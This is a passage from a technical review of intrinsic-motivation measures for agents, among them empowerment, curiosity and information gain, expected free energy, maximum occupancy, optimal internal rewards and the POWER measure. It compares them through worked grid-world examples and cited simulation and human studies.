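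| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

Klyubin and colleagues compared each maze cell's ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest routes from that cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average routes, although the match was only rough. They propose treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which gives it zero empowerment. A predator in the maze would therefore lower the empowerment of nearby cells but leave the distances unchanged.

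*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) made a larger comparison using closeness centrality, a measure from network analysis. It represented each world as a graph, with a node for every state and a link for every action that leads from one state to another. A node's closeness centrality is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. In the two rooms, the distances from the door to the other 18 cells add up to 48, so its centrality is 0.375. An outer corner, whose distances add up to 82, has a centrality of 0.22. Calculating centrality requires the whole graph, not only the part within the horizon that is enough to calculate empowerment.

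Their first world was the grid with a pushable box. Starting with the agent on top of the box, they followed every possible sequence of 30 actions and obtained a graph of 419,121 states. They then compared centrality with three-, five- and seven-step empowerment, with the agent at different positions around the box. Where the box was within reach, the two measures rose together. In his thesis, Anthony repeated the comparison with graphs grown from two other starting positions and found the same pattern, although the centrality values changed.

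The highest score in this world belongs to an agent standing on top of the box, because it can step off in any direction and start pushing. The agent can start there, but it can never return once it has stepped off. The top-ranked state can therefore be one that no plan will reach.

The second graph was scale-free, meaning that a few nodes have many links and most have only a few. Anthony and colleagues started with three connected nodes and added others until there were 400,000. They gave each new node three links, favoring connections to nodes that already had many. They calculated empowerment for horizons of two to seven steps. Even two-step empowerment matched centrality well among the most central nodes, and three-step empowerment matched it better.

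These results are not very surprising. Actions in both worlds were deterministic, so empowerment reduced to counting the nodes reachable within n steps, and a node with many others nearby usually has a low average distance too. Anthony and colleagues concede that a local version of centrality would probably have produced a similar correlation, and they describe the comparison as a "sanity check". They plot the relationship but give no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to compare across horizons.

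The match also depends on the world being similar throughout. Salge and colleagues point out that conditions just beyond the horizon could be completely different. Anthony gives the example of a grid with dozens of evenly spaced boxes. The most central position is in the middle of them, but an agent that can reach only the nearest box would find many equally good places and have no reason to go to the middle.

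### Horizons that are too short or too long

In the box world, empowerment was constant wherever the box was out of reach. With a three-step horizon, an agent ten cells from the box scored the same as one a hundred cells away, so seeking higher empowerment gave it no reason to walk towards the box. Anthony calls this failure "blindness".

The scale-free graph produced the opposite failure, which he calls "boredom". Such graphs have short routes between almost all pairs of nodes. Within seven steps, agents at the more central nodes could reach nearly every node, so these central nodes had almost identical scores even though some were much more central than others.

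Both failures appear in the two rooms. If the agent may also stand still, the number of cells it can reach and the corresponding empowerment are:

| Horizon | Outer corner | Centre of a room | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 3 steps | 8 cells, 3.00 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
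| 8 steps | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits |

An agent that looks one or two steps ahead settles in the centre of a room, while one that looks three steps ahead goes to the door. With eight steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so it has no reason to go anywhere. Extra computing power would therefore not solve the problem, even if it were freely available.

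Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest possible horizon and lengthening it only if the agent can see no useful differences. This would help an agent far from a box, but it would fail in the two rooms, because a one-step horizon is enough to distinguish the centre of a room from a corner. The agent would keep that horizon and never find out that the door is better placed.

Better sensors can also make empowerment the same in every state. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so with four possible moves, empowerment is 2 bits per step wherever the agent stands. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who had to act through mortals because they were too powerful to find the world interesting. On this view, an agent needs limits on its power and perception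 for empowerment to distinguish between states. This partly supports Anthony's view that limits help to structure behaviour, though the benefit here comes from a horizon of the right length, which someone still has to choose.

### The price of looking ahead

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million ten-step sequences. In a noisy version of the 100-cell maze, a straightforward ten-step calculation would need a table of almost a billion probabilities for each starting cell, and every iteration of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm would go through the whole table.

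If outcomes are certain and the agent knows the whole state, it can save computation by keeping a list of the distinct states it could have reached so far and extending that list one step at a time. In the two rooms, the list never holds more than 19 cells, however long the horizon. This method fails with noise, because two sequences that usually end in the same cell may have different probabilities of ending elsewhere. Anthony later made longer horizons practical by limiting how many sequences the agent keeps.

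The agent's model is also hard to obtain. Estimating its probabilities from experience would require trying each action sequence several times from the same state. Anthony considers this implausible for animals and impractical in games, because neither an animal nor a player can keep resetting the world. Observing what usually follows an action is not enough either. An agent that goes outdoors only in dry weather will find that going outdoors predicts dry weather, even though it does not control the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by what happens when the agent deliberately intervenes, with any common cause ruled out.

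### Pendulums and other continuous systems

A robot arm or a pendulum has infinitely many possible positions and forces, so an agent cannot list them all. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, avoid the list by assuming that the agent's actions are weak. They first calculate where the system would go if the agent did nothing. They then calculate how much a small push at each moment would change the final state. These effects form a matrix F, and for small pushes the change in the state is approximately

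Δx = F Δa + noise.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, this is a Gaussian channel, whose capacity engineers have long known how to calculate. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the agent's influence into independent directions. Let ρᵢ be the strength of the system's response in direction i, and σᵢ the share of the agent's limited power P that goes into pushing in that direction. Empowerment is then

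E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ are not negative and add up to P.

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The best division of power is found by water-filling, which starts with the most responsive direction and adds weaker ones only when there is enough power. Suppose one direction has a strength of 4 and another has a strength of 1. With a total power of 0.5, the agent should put everything into the stronger direction, for 0.79 bits. With a total power of 1, it should put 0.875 into the stronger and 0.125 into the weaker, for 1.17 bits. An even split would give about 1.08 bits.

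Tiomkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum that started hanging straight down. The agent could apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre, too little to lift the pendulum in one go. It looked half a second ahead and always chose the action that most increased its empowerment. The pendulum swung back and forth in growing arcs, reached the top after about 13 seconds, and stayed there with only tiny corrections.

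The agent raised the pendulum without being rewarded for it. The upright position has the highest empowerment because it is unstable. A slight push there decides which way the pendulum will fall, and the effect of the push grows over the next half second. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity keeps pulling it back, so the same push changes less. Tiomkin and colleagues show more generally that when the agent's actions are weak, empowerment depends on how sensitive the system is to them.

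A second test used a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from another. The agent balanced both rods upright, even though it could apply torque only at the joint between them. In a third test, it balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart.

These problems are hard for a learner that is rewarded only when it succeeds, because it has to swing the pendulum for a long time before it receives any reward. But the agent did not have to learn the dynamics, since the researchers gave it the equations of motion. They argue that it could instead estimate the dynamics near its current state from data. They also had to assume a level of noise in the agent's observations, which determines how finely it can distinguish outcomes. In all three tests, the position that designers usually ask for was also the most sensitive one. If the task were to bring a swinging pendulum to rest at the bottom, an agent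 that maximised empowerment would work against that goal.

### What the number leaves out

Empowerment ranks states without specifying which outcome an agent should bring about once there. The door scores 3.91 bits over three steps because the agent can reach 15 cells from it, but the score doesn't favour any of those cells. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum don't favour one either, since they make all 15 equally likely. An agent that looks three steps ahead therefore stays at the door once it gets there.

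The measure also gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight. A panel with 64 colour settings gives an agent 6 bits of empowerment if its camera can tell the colours apart, while a door that it can open or close gives it 1 bit. Most people locked in a room would rather control the door than the panel. A fatal fall also counts if the agent can sense it. Adding the fall to eight other outcomes raises empowerment from 3 bits to 3.17, as much as adding a useful place would. The greedy rule would still keep the agent from jumping, because its empowerment afterwards would be zero.

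Anthony was more concerned about what happens after the horizon. Suppose two states each give an agent access to eight rooms within three steps. In the first, every room locks permanently once the agent enters, while in the second, every room leads to more rooms. Both states have a three-step empowerment of 3 bits. A longer horizon would distinguish them but might make other states look alike.

Empowerment also does not reward learning about the world. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of control can be satisfied in a world it hardly knows. It would have no reason to look for a door missing from its model.

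## Other intrinsic measures and the goals they produce

Some alternatives to empowerment reward an agent for learning how its world works, by scoring its predictions, while others score how varied its behaviour is. These measures can lead the same agent to quite different places, especially when part of the world is noisy. Suppose that every move in the right-hand room goes in a random direction, regardless of the agent's choice, while the left-hand room and the door work normally.

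### Prediction error

An agent can measure its surprise at an outcome as −log₂ p(s′|s,a), where p is the probability its model gave to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The calculation needs only a predictive model and a record of what happened. An agent that maximises surprise goes wherever its predictions are worst.

At first this leads it to unfamiliar places, which is a sensible way to explore. Suppose the agent starts with no idea where a move will take it and predicts by counting, as if it had already seen each of the four directions once. If it repeats one move from the centre of a room, its average surprise is:

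| Attempt | Quiet room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 2nd | 1.32 bits | 2.07 bits |
| 5th | 0.68 bits | 2.14 bits |
| 11th | 0.35 bits | 2.13 bits |
| 101st | 0.04 bits | 2.02 bits |

The surprise fades as the agent learns in the quiet room, but in the noisy room it can never fall below 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely outcomes. It rises slightly there at first because the agent mistakes a few random results for a pattern.

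An agent that seeks surprise therefore ends up in the noisy room. Whenever chance pushes it out to the door, it walks straight back in, so in the long run it spends 36 of every 37 steps there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that finds a television showing static and never stops watching.

### Learning progress

One remedy is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself:

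LP(t) = e(t − k) − e(t),

where e(t) is the agent's recent average error and k is how far back it compares. The agent needs a separate record of past errors for each place or activity, and somebody has to choose k. It then seeks out whatever it is getting better at.

Between the first and eleventh attempts, the error falls by 1.65 bits in the quiet room and rises by 0.13 bits in the noisy one. The agent therefore practises in the quiet room. The error in the noisy room later falls as the agent unlearns its false patterns, but only by about 0.1 bits over the next 90 attempts.

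An agent guided by learning progress may give up too early on a skill that shows no improvement in the first few attempts, because at that stage the skill looks like noise. Once the agent can predict everything that is predictable, progress is zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer either room. Some learning agents use learning progress more narrowly, to choose which goals to practise.

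### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an outcome teaches the agent about the rules of its world. If θ stands for the unknown rules, the expected gain from taking action a in state s is

I(θ;S′|s,a) = H(θ|s,a) − H(θ|S′,s,a).

This requires more than a single model, because the agent has to keep a probability for each set of rules that might be true.

Suppose the agent is at the centre of the right-hand room and thinks it equally likely that moves there are reliable or completely random. Its first move gives it 0.55 bits of information, on average, about which is true. If the move takes the agent in an unexpected direction, it knows the room is random. Every later move still brings 2 bits of surprise but no information, so the agent leaves.

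Researchers disagree about whether agents that seek information gain avoid the noisy TV problem. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, report that simulated agents of this kind eventually lose interest in randomness. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* describes a person who watches static forever because they do not know that it contains no hidden messages. Both can be right, depending on which rules the agent considers possible. An agent will stop watching if it can conclude that the static is random, but may continue if it can always imagine a more complicated code.

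Information gain differs from novelty, which rewards visiting states that the agent has rarely seen, even when it knows how to reach them. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both in simple agents that kept tables and in agents with learned world models. But an agent seeking information gain also pushes against every wall to check that it is solid, and it loses this motive once it knows all the rules. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) found promising signs that a reward inspired by empowerment could also drive exploration, but called for more research before treating it as an alternative to information gain.

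### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between an agent's past and future observations. Looking one step back and one step ahead, it is

I(Sₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ).

The agent needs only the statistics of its own observations and does not have to know what its actions do. The measure's first term rewards variety and its second penalises unpredictability, so the agent seeks observations that are varied but predictable.

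In the quiet version of the two rooms, shuttling between two cells scores 1 bit. Choosing every move at random scores about 2.5 bits, because the agent visits all 19 cells but cannot predict its next one well. Walking round the edge of a room scores 3 bits, because the agent visits eight cells and always knows which comes next. The agent could approach 4 bits by making many circuits of one room, then many of the other. If the right-hand room is noisy, staying there scores only about 1.5 bits, so the agent scores higher by circling the left-hand room.

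The main weakness is that the agent does not have to cause any of the order it observes. An agent standing still in front of a wall display that cycles through 64 colours would get 6 bits of predictive information.

### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations that its built-in model prefers. It chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives one form of this quantity for a single time step:

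G = D(Q(o)‖P(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))].

Here Q(o) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts for a course of action, and P(o) is the distribution it prefers. The first term, risk, is the divergence between them. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. The agent therefore needs preferences and a model of its world and sensors.

In the two rooms, the agent senses its cell exactly, so ambiguity is zero. If it prefers all 19 cells equally, any reliable move has a G of 4.25 bits, while a move from the centre of the noisy room has a G of 2.25 bits. Random movement lowers G by spreading the agent's predicted observations more evenly, so the agent heads for the noisy room. If that room scrambled the agent's location sensor instead of its movement, G would be 4.25 bits there too, and the agent would no longer be drawn to it.

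The result reverses if the agent's preferences, P(o), give each cell of the left-hand room a probability of 0.1 and every other cell 0.01. A reliable move within that room then has a G of 3.32 bits, compared with 4.64 bits for a move from the noisy centre, so the agent stays on the left. An extreme case is the "dark room" problem, in which an agent that prefers warmth, food and shelter shuts itself in a dark room that has all three and never comes out.

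The preferences also make it hard to say that the agent has no task. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world with an unlimited horizon and discounting, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising an ordinary reward. The reward for each state is the logarithm of the preference for it. Kiefer accepts that preferences work much like a reward in practice, but notes that some versions of the theory take them from the model the agent uses for prediction, so the designer does not have to write them separately.

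### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that agents should try to follow as wide a variety of future paths as possible. The value of a state under their maximum occupancy principle is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ[αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ,aₜ)].

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The researchers show that entropy is the only smooth measure that is higher for less probable paths and adds up over the parts of a path. This additivity lets the agent calculate the value of a state from the values of its successors. Mutual information does not add up in this way, so an agent cannot calculate empowerment by the same method.

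The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp{[βH(S′|s,a) + γΣp(s′|s,a)V(s′)]/α}.

To use this formula, the agent must know the transition probabilities and the actions available in each state. Its behaviour depends heavily on which actions are listed. If pushing against a wall counts as an action in the two rooms, every cell offers four actions and has the same value, so the agent wanders at random. If the agent cannot choose moves into walls, as in the researchers' grid worlds, open positions have higher values. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0, the centre of a room is worth 16.0 bits, the door 15.3 and an outer corner 14.9. From the centre, the agent moves towards the door 31% of the time and in each of the other directions about 23% of the time. It visits both rooms and does not settle in one place.

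When β is zero, noise adds no value in itself. When β is 1 and wall pushes count, each step at the noisy centre is worth 4 bits, twice as much as in the quiet room, so the agent goes to the centre. The 2026 review illustrates the extreme case with a gambler who can never leave a roulette table with an enormous number of possible bets.

### What occupancy agents did in simulation

In their main test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used a grid of four 5-by-5 rooms with food in one corner of each. The occupancy agent had up to nine actions, including standing still, and could store 100 units of energy. It lost one unit per step and died at zero. The researchers compared it with a random walker and with an agent rewarded for staying alive, which also received a tiny reward for reaching food. They made the rewarded agent act randomly 45% of the time so that it would survive about as long as the occupancy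 agent.

Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms and, unless each meal provided very little energy, visited every location. The rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source, while the random walker starved before seeing much. When the occupancy agent's energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment alternated between the middle of a room and the food. One that minimised expected free energy, with a slight preference for food, stayed at the food.

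The researchers then made one of the rooms noisy. The occupancy agent spent more time there as β rose, but less as γ rose, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it cannot reliably reach food from a noisy room.

The occupancy agent's behavior was similarly varied in other simulations. In one, a mouse had to lure a cat away from food by running around an obstacle. The occupancy agent ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the rewarded agent's circuits were clockwise. In another, the agents controlled a cart with a pole attached. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the rewarded agent kept it nearly upright.

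These comparisons show that the agents behave differently, but not that the occupancy agent behaves better, because the researchers designed it to vary its behavior and then measured variety. In several tests, they made the comparison fairer by matching the agents for survival, so the extra variety did not come from living longer.

### Are they all constrained entropy maximisation?

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are versions of one principle, in which an agent maximises entropy under a constraint:

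| Measure | What the agent keeps varied | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Actions and the observations they lead to | Observations must depend reliably on actions |
| Active inference | Future states and courses of action | Observations must fit the agent's model or preferences |
| Maximum occupancy | Paths of actions and states | None stated, but Kiefer argues that survival is built in |

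The case for empowerment follows from its definition, which uses the mutual information H(O) − H(O|A). An agent increases this by making its observations varied but predictable from its actions. Occupancy also fits, because a negative β rewards varied actions with predictable results, which approximates empowerment. For active inference, Kiefer relies on a broader version of the theory that also rewards entropy over courses of action. This addresses a proof by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues that an agent minimising expected free energy alone always makes the same choice in the same state, except when options tie.

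To express empowerment as a kind of free energy, Kiefer sets the mutual information between a course of action π and the final observation o equal to H(π) − H(o|π), but the second term should be H(π|o). Under his formula, an agent in a sealed one-cell room could score 2 bits by choosing among four moves, although it has no control over anything. The broader comparison still holds because he gives the correct identities elsewhere, but this derivation does not support it.

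The common form also predicts very little by itself. In the quiet two rooms, an agent maximizing three-step empowerment goes to the door and stays there, one maximizing occupancy keeps moving, and one minimizing expected free energy goes wherever it prefers to be. The constraints account for nearly all of these differences.

### Does the survival constraint explain the goals?

Kiefer claims that occupancy agents look goal-directed because their designers built survival into the problem. In the simulations, a dead agent can only do nothing and stays dead, so death has zero entropy and the agent avoids it. But a real body decays when it dies, and its parts can end up in a huge number of arrangements. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an agent that maximises entropy, unless the agent already distinguishes itself from its surroundings.

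The objection depends on β. In most of the simulations β was zero, so only the agent's choice of action counted, and a decaying body doesn't choose actions. The published version of *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* partly concedes this by noting that death may be lower in the entropy the agent itself causes. But the objection holds if β is 1. A living agent with nine reliable moves then gets at most 3.17 bits per step, whereas it would get almost 10 bits if death scattered its body among 1,000 equally likely arrangements at every step.

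Even with β at zero, survival depends on how the designer lists the actions. If a dead agent could still choose among nine useless moves, death would be at least as good as life, and the agent would have no reason to eat. In a related test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues scored an agent by how close it came to choosing evenly among the available actions. A dead agent had only one action and so met that standard perfectly. The agent therefore had no reason to avoid death, and it soon died.

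Another of their simulations suggests that survival is only part of the explanation. An agent shared a 5-by-5 arena with a pet that moved at random, and could open or close a fence that restricted only the pet. Neither the agent nor the pet needed energy or could die. When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time, but when β was 1, the agent kept it open almost all the time because a free pet made the future less predictable. An observer might think the agent's goal was to free the pet, although the agent was only increasing entropy.

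Kiefer is therefore right about the most lifelike behaviour, such as finding food and escaping the cat. It disappears without a suitable definition of death, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves call such end states critical for interesting behaviour. Even when nothing can die, entropy can still produce simpler behaviour that looks purposeful, but the designer has to decide what counts as part of the state. If Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had omitted the pet's position, the agent would have had no reason to leave the fence open.

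### Which measure fits people?

People often explore without being told to, so their behaviour might show which measure is most realistic. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. They explained the controls but gave no objective and showed no score. They counted how many of the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, each person unlocked.

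For each player, Lidayan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the states visited, the average information gain, and the total one-step empowerment of the states the player experienced. They estimated information gain from log(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player had tried an action in a state. With logarithms in base 2, the first try adds 1 bit and the tenth adds about 0.14. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked significantly more achievements, but information gain had no consistent relationship to achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better one later.

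These correlations do not show that players were trying to maximise either measure. Achievements in Crafter mark the meaningful changes a player can make, so the score is already close to a measure of control. A player who only wanted to build tools would also reach more states, which would raise the empowerment total, since that total is summed over states. Most players had played video games before, and more than half had played Minecraft, so many probably arrived with an idea of what to do.

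The same study found more direct evidence of goals in children's self-talk. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal aloud, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is very small, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

The researchers also trained artificial agents for a million steps each. One maximised an estimate of state entropy, and another received rewards at the boundary between familiar and new regions. Both explored less well than the adults. The entropy-seeking agent reached lower entropy than the other trained agents, so a poor result may mean that a measure is hard to optimise rather than flawed.

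Modirshanechi and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the measures more clearly. They asked 63 people to find a rewarding image five times in a network of 61 images, and analysed data from 57 of the participants. Fifty images formed a noisy region, where two of the three actions led to another image in that region at random. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice they could reach only one.

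Participants whose reachable goal was worth 2 francs kept exploring the noisy region, and their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. Failure to learn the layout does not fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole route to the goal. Simulated agents that sought information gain stopped seeking out the noisy region, while a model of novelty-seeking reproduced the main patterns in people's behaviour. An earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise or uncertainty.

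Novelty-seeking tends to spread visits over more states, so these results fit the link with entropy in Crafter. But both novelty studies gave people a goal to find, and the 2-franc group had a good reason to keep looking for a better one. A few participants explored the noisy region after they had already found the 4-franc image. Because they had nothing more to gain, they were the closest that experiment came to people exploring without a task.

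## What standard applies when no task is given

Agents with different intrinsic measures behave differently in the same world, and each does well by its own measure. Calling one more rational than the others therefore requires a separate standard. That standard might come from whatever produced the agent, the tasks it may receive later, one objective that needs no further justification, or the rules of its world.

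### A standard set by evolution or a designer

Monkeys will work for hours on a mechanical puzzle without any reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain such behaviour by separating the reward that guides an agent while it learns from fitness, the measure of how well the agent did over its whole life. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two as one. For an animal, fitness would be reproductive success.

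They define the optimal reward problem as finding

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all reward functions r that the agent can use.

Here h is the history of everything that happens when a given agent learns with reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The agent's learning method stays fixed, so the best reward depends on the agent as well as on its world. A reward that copies fitness is one of the candidates, so r* can never do worse than that reward, but how much better it can do is an open question.

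In one experiment, the agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

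In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for eating, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening an empty box was therefore penalized less than doing nothing. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, which would have looked like play to someone who watched only that half. It was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, and over its lifetime it ate more than an agent with the best reward function based on eating alone.

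### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

A second experiment shows a much larger effect. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could not see the worm until it reached it, and did not remember which corridors it had already checked. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms, because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before and it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate an average of 60.5, and one with the best internal reward ate 408.7.

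That reward was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took ten steps ago adds 0.89, about six times as much as a meal. The bird that ate the most was mainly rewarded for variety.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards make up for an agent's limits. To test this, they let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead in these corridors, so when it could plan that far, a reward for eating alone was already optimal. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the reward for variety helped, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

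They also tested birds with other limits over 200,000 steps. In one world, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two cells in a dark room. In another, a fan blew the bird away from the food, but its model could not represent the link between the wind and the food's position. The number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps was:

| Limit | Reward for eating only | Best internal reward | Comparison agent |
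|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of which corridors it has checked | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 (remembers them) |
| Cannot tell two dark cells apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 (avoids the dark room) |
| Cannot model the wind | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 (takes the long way round) |

The bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised places where the bird's model was often wrong, so the bird walked around the room. An agent that seeks surprise would have gone in. One set of rounded reward values worked almost as well as the best set in both the dark and windy worlds.

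The researchers built these small worlds and chose reward features they expected to help with each limit, so the size of the gains may not carry over to other settings. They also found gains on an established problem in which the agent swings up a two-part arm. Searching for a good reward takes a lot of computation, however. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life instead of trying thousands of candidates.

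On this account, an agent is rational if its reward leads to high fitness, even though the agent never considers fitness. This resembles bounded optimality, except that the designer also chooses the reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they relate to evolutionary success. But the account needs a fitness measure. If a designer builds an agent only to see what it does, there may be no such measure, and then the account provides no way to judge whether the agent has done well.

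### Being ready for an unknown task

Another possible standard is how well an agent's position would serve a task that arrives later. Suppose an agent in the two rooms will be told to go to one of the other 18 cells, each equally likely. The door is the best place to wait, because the trip from there takes 2.67 moves on average, compared with 3.11 from the centre of a room and 4.56 from an outer corner.

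The answer depends on the likely tasks. If 80% involve cells in the left room and the rest cells in the right, the centre of the left room becomes the best place to wait, with an average of 2.0 moves. An agent that maximises three-step empowerment would wait at the door in either case.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define a measure that covers every kind of reward. They take a distribution over reward functions R and define the POWER of a state s as

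POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R. They subtract R(s) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 if the rewards are between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose an agent in the two rooms can also stand still, and the reward in each cell is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1). If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent has five cells to choose from at the centre of a room, which gives a POWER of 0.83, and three at the door, which gives 0.75. If γ is close to 1, it can walk to the best of all 19 cells and stay there, so POWER is about 0.95 everywhere. Choosing γ causes the same difficulty as choosing the horizon for empowerment.

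Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more POWER. Their result applies when the states can be relabelled so that every option from state B has a match among the options from state A. Any distribution over reward functions can be turned into a set of versions by swapping which states receive which rewards. A has more POWER than B in at least as many of these versions as B has more than A. Under further conditions on how the options connect, a similar result holds for optimal actions.

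A junction with one locked room on the left and three on the right shows why. A far-sighted agent cares only about the room it ends up in. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them, so going right is optimal in three-quarters of cases.

The proofs assume a finite Markov decision process and an agent that knows its current state and behaves optimally, which an agent with limited computing power may not do. "Most" also means most ways of swapping the rewards, so an agent that wants what is in the left room should still go left. Real tasks may not be spread evenly over the possible swaps.

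These theorems are about agents that already have a reward function, but POWER also gives an agent without one a reason to prefer some states. If the task will come from the chosen distribution and the agent will then perform it optimally, POWER is a rescaled version of the future reward it can expect. Empowerment has no such interpretation. In the earlier example, the panel with 64 colours gave 6 bits of empowerment and the door gave 1 bit. If each colour has its own random reward, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 0.98 with the panel and 0.67 with the door. If rewards don't depend on colour, the panel's POWER falls to 0.5, while the door's stays at 0.67. However, using POWER requires someone to decide which rewards are likely, while using empowerment does not.

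### Does empowerment make an agent ready?

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a one-way link between achieving goals and empowerment. They consider a human with one of N possible goals and a robot that does not know which. Their measure of power, which is different from POWER, combines the human's probabilities of achieving each goal if they pursued it. They treat the robot's behaviour as fixed in the proof, so the same mathematics applies to any agent that will receive one of N goals.

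The link goes through goal revelation, the mutual information between the agent's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. In the simplest case, the goals are equally likely, no outcome satisfies two of them, and the agent succeeds with average probability p, which is at least 1/N. Then

log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1) ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment,

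where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p.

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess the goal from the outcome. If the agent usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into a minimum number of bits that the outcome carries about the goal. The second inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions, and empowerment is the most information those actions could carry. Empowerment here covers the whole sequence of states and allows the agent to react as it goes. An agent that can achieve any of four goals 90% of the time must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment.

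But high empowerment does not guarantee success. In one of their examples, the human has four goals and three steps. The robot can let the human flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or it can freeze the switches so that the human can pursue the goals. Letting the human flip the switches gives them 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of achieving any goal, while freezing the switches gives them 3.70 bits and certain success. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment would let the human flip the switches.

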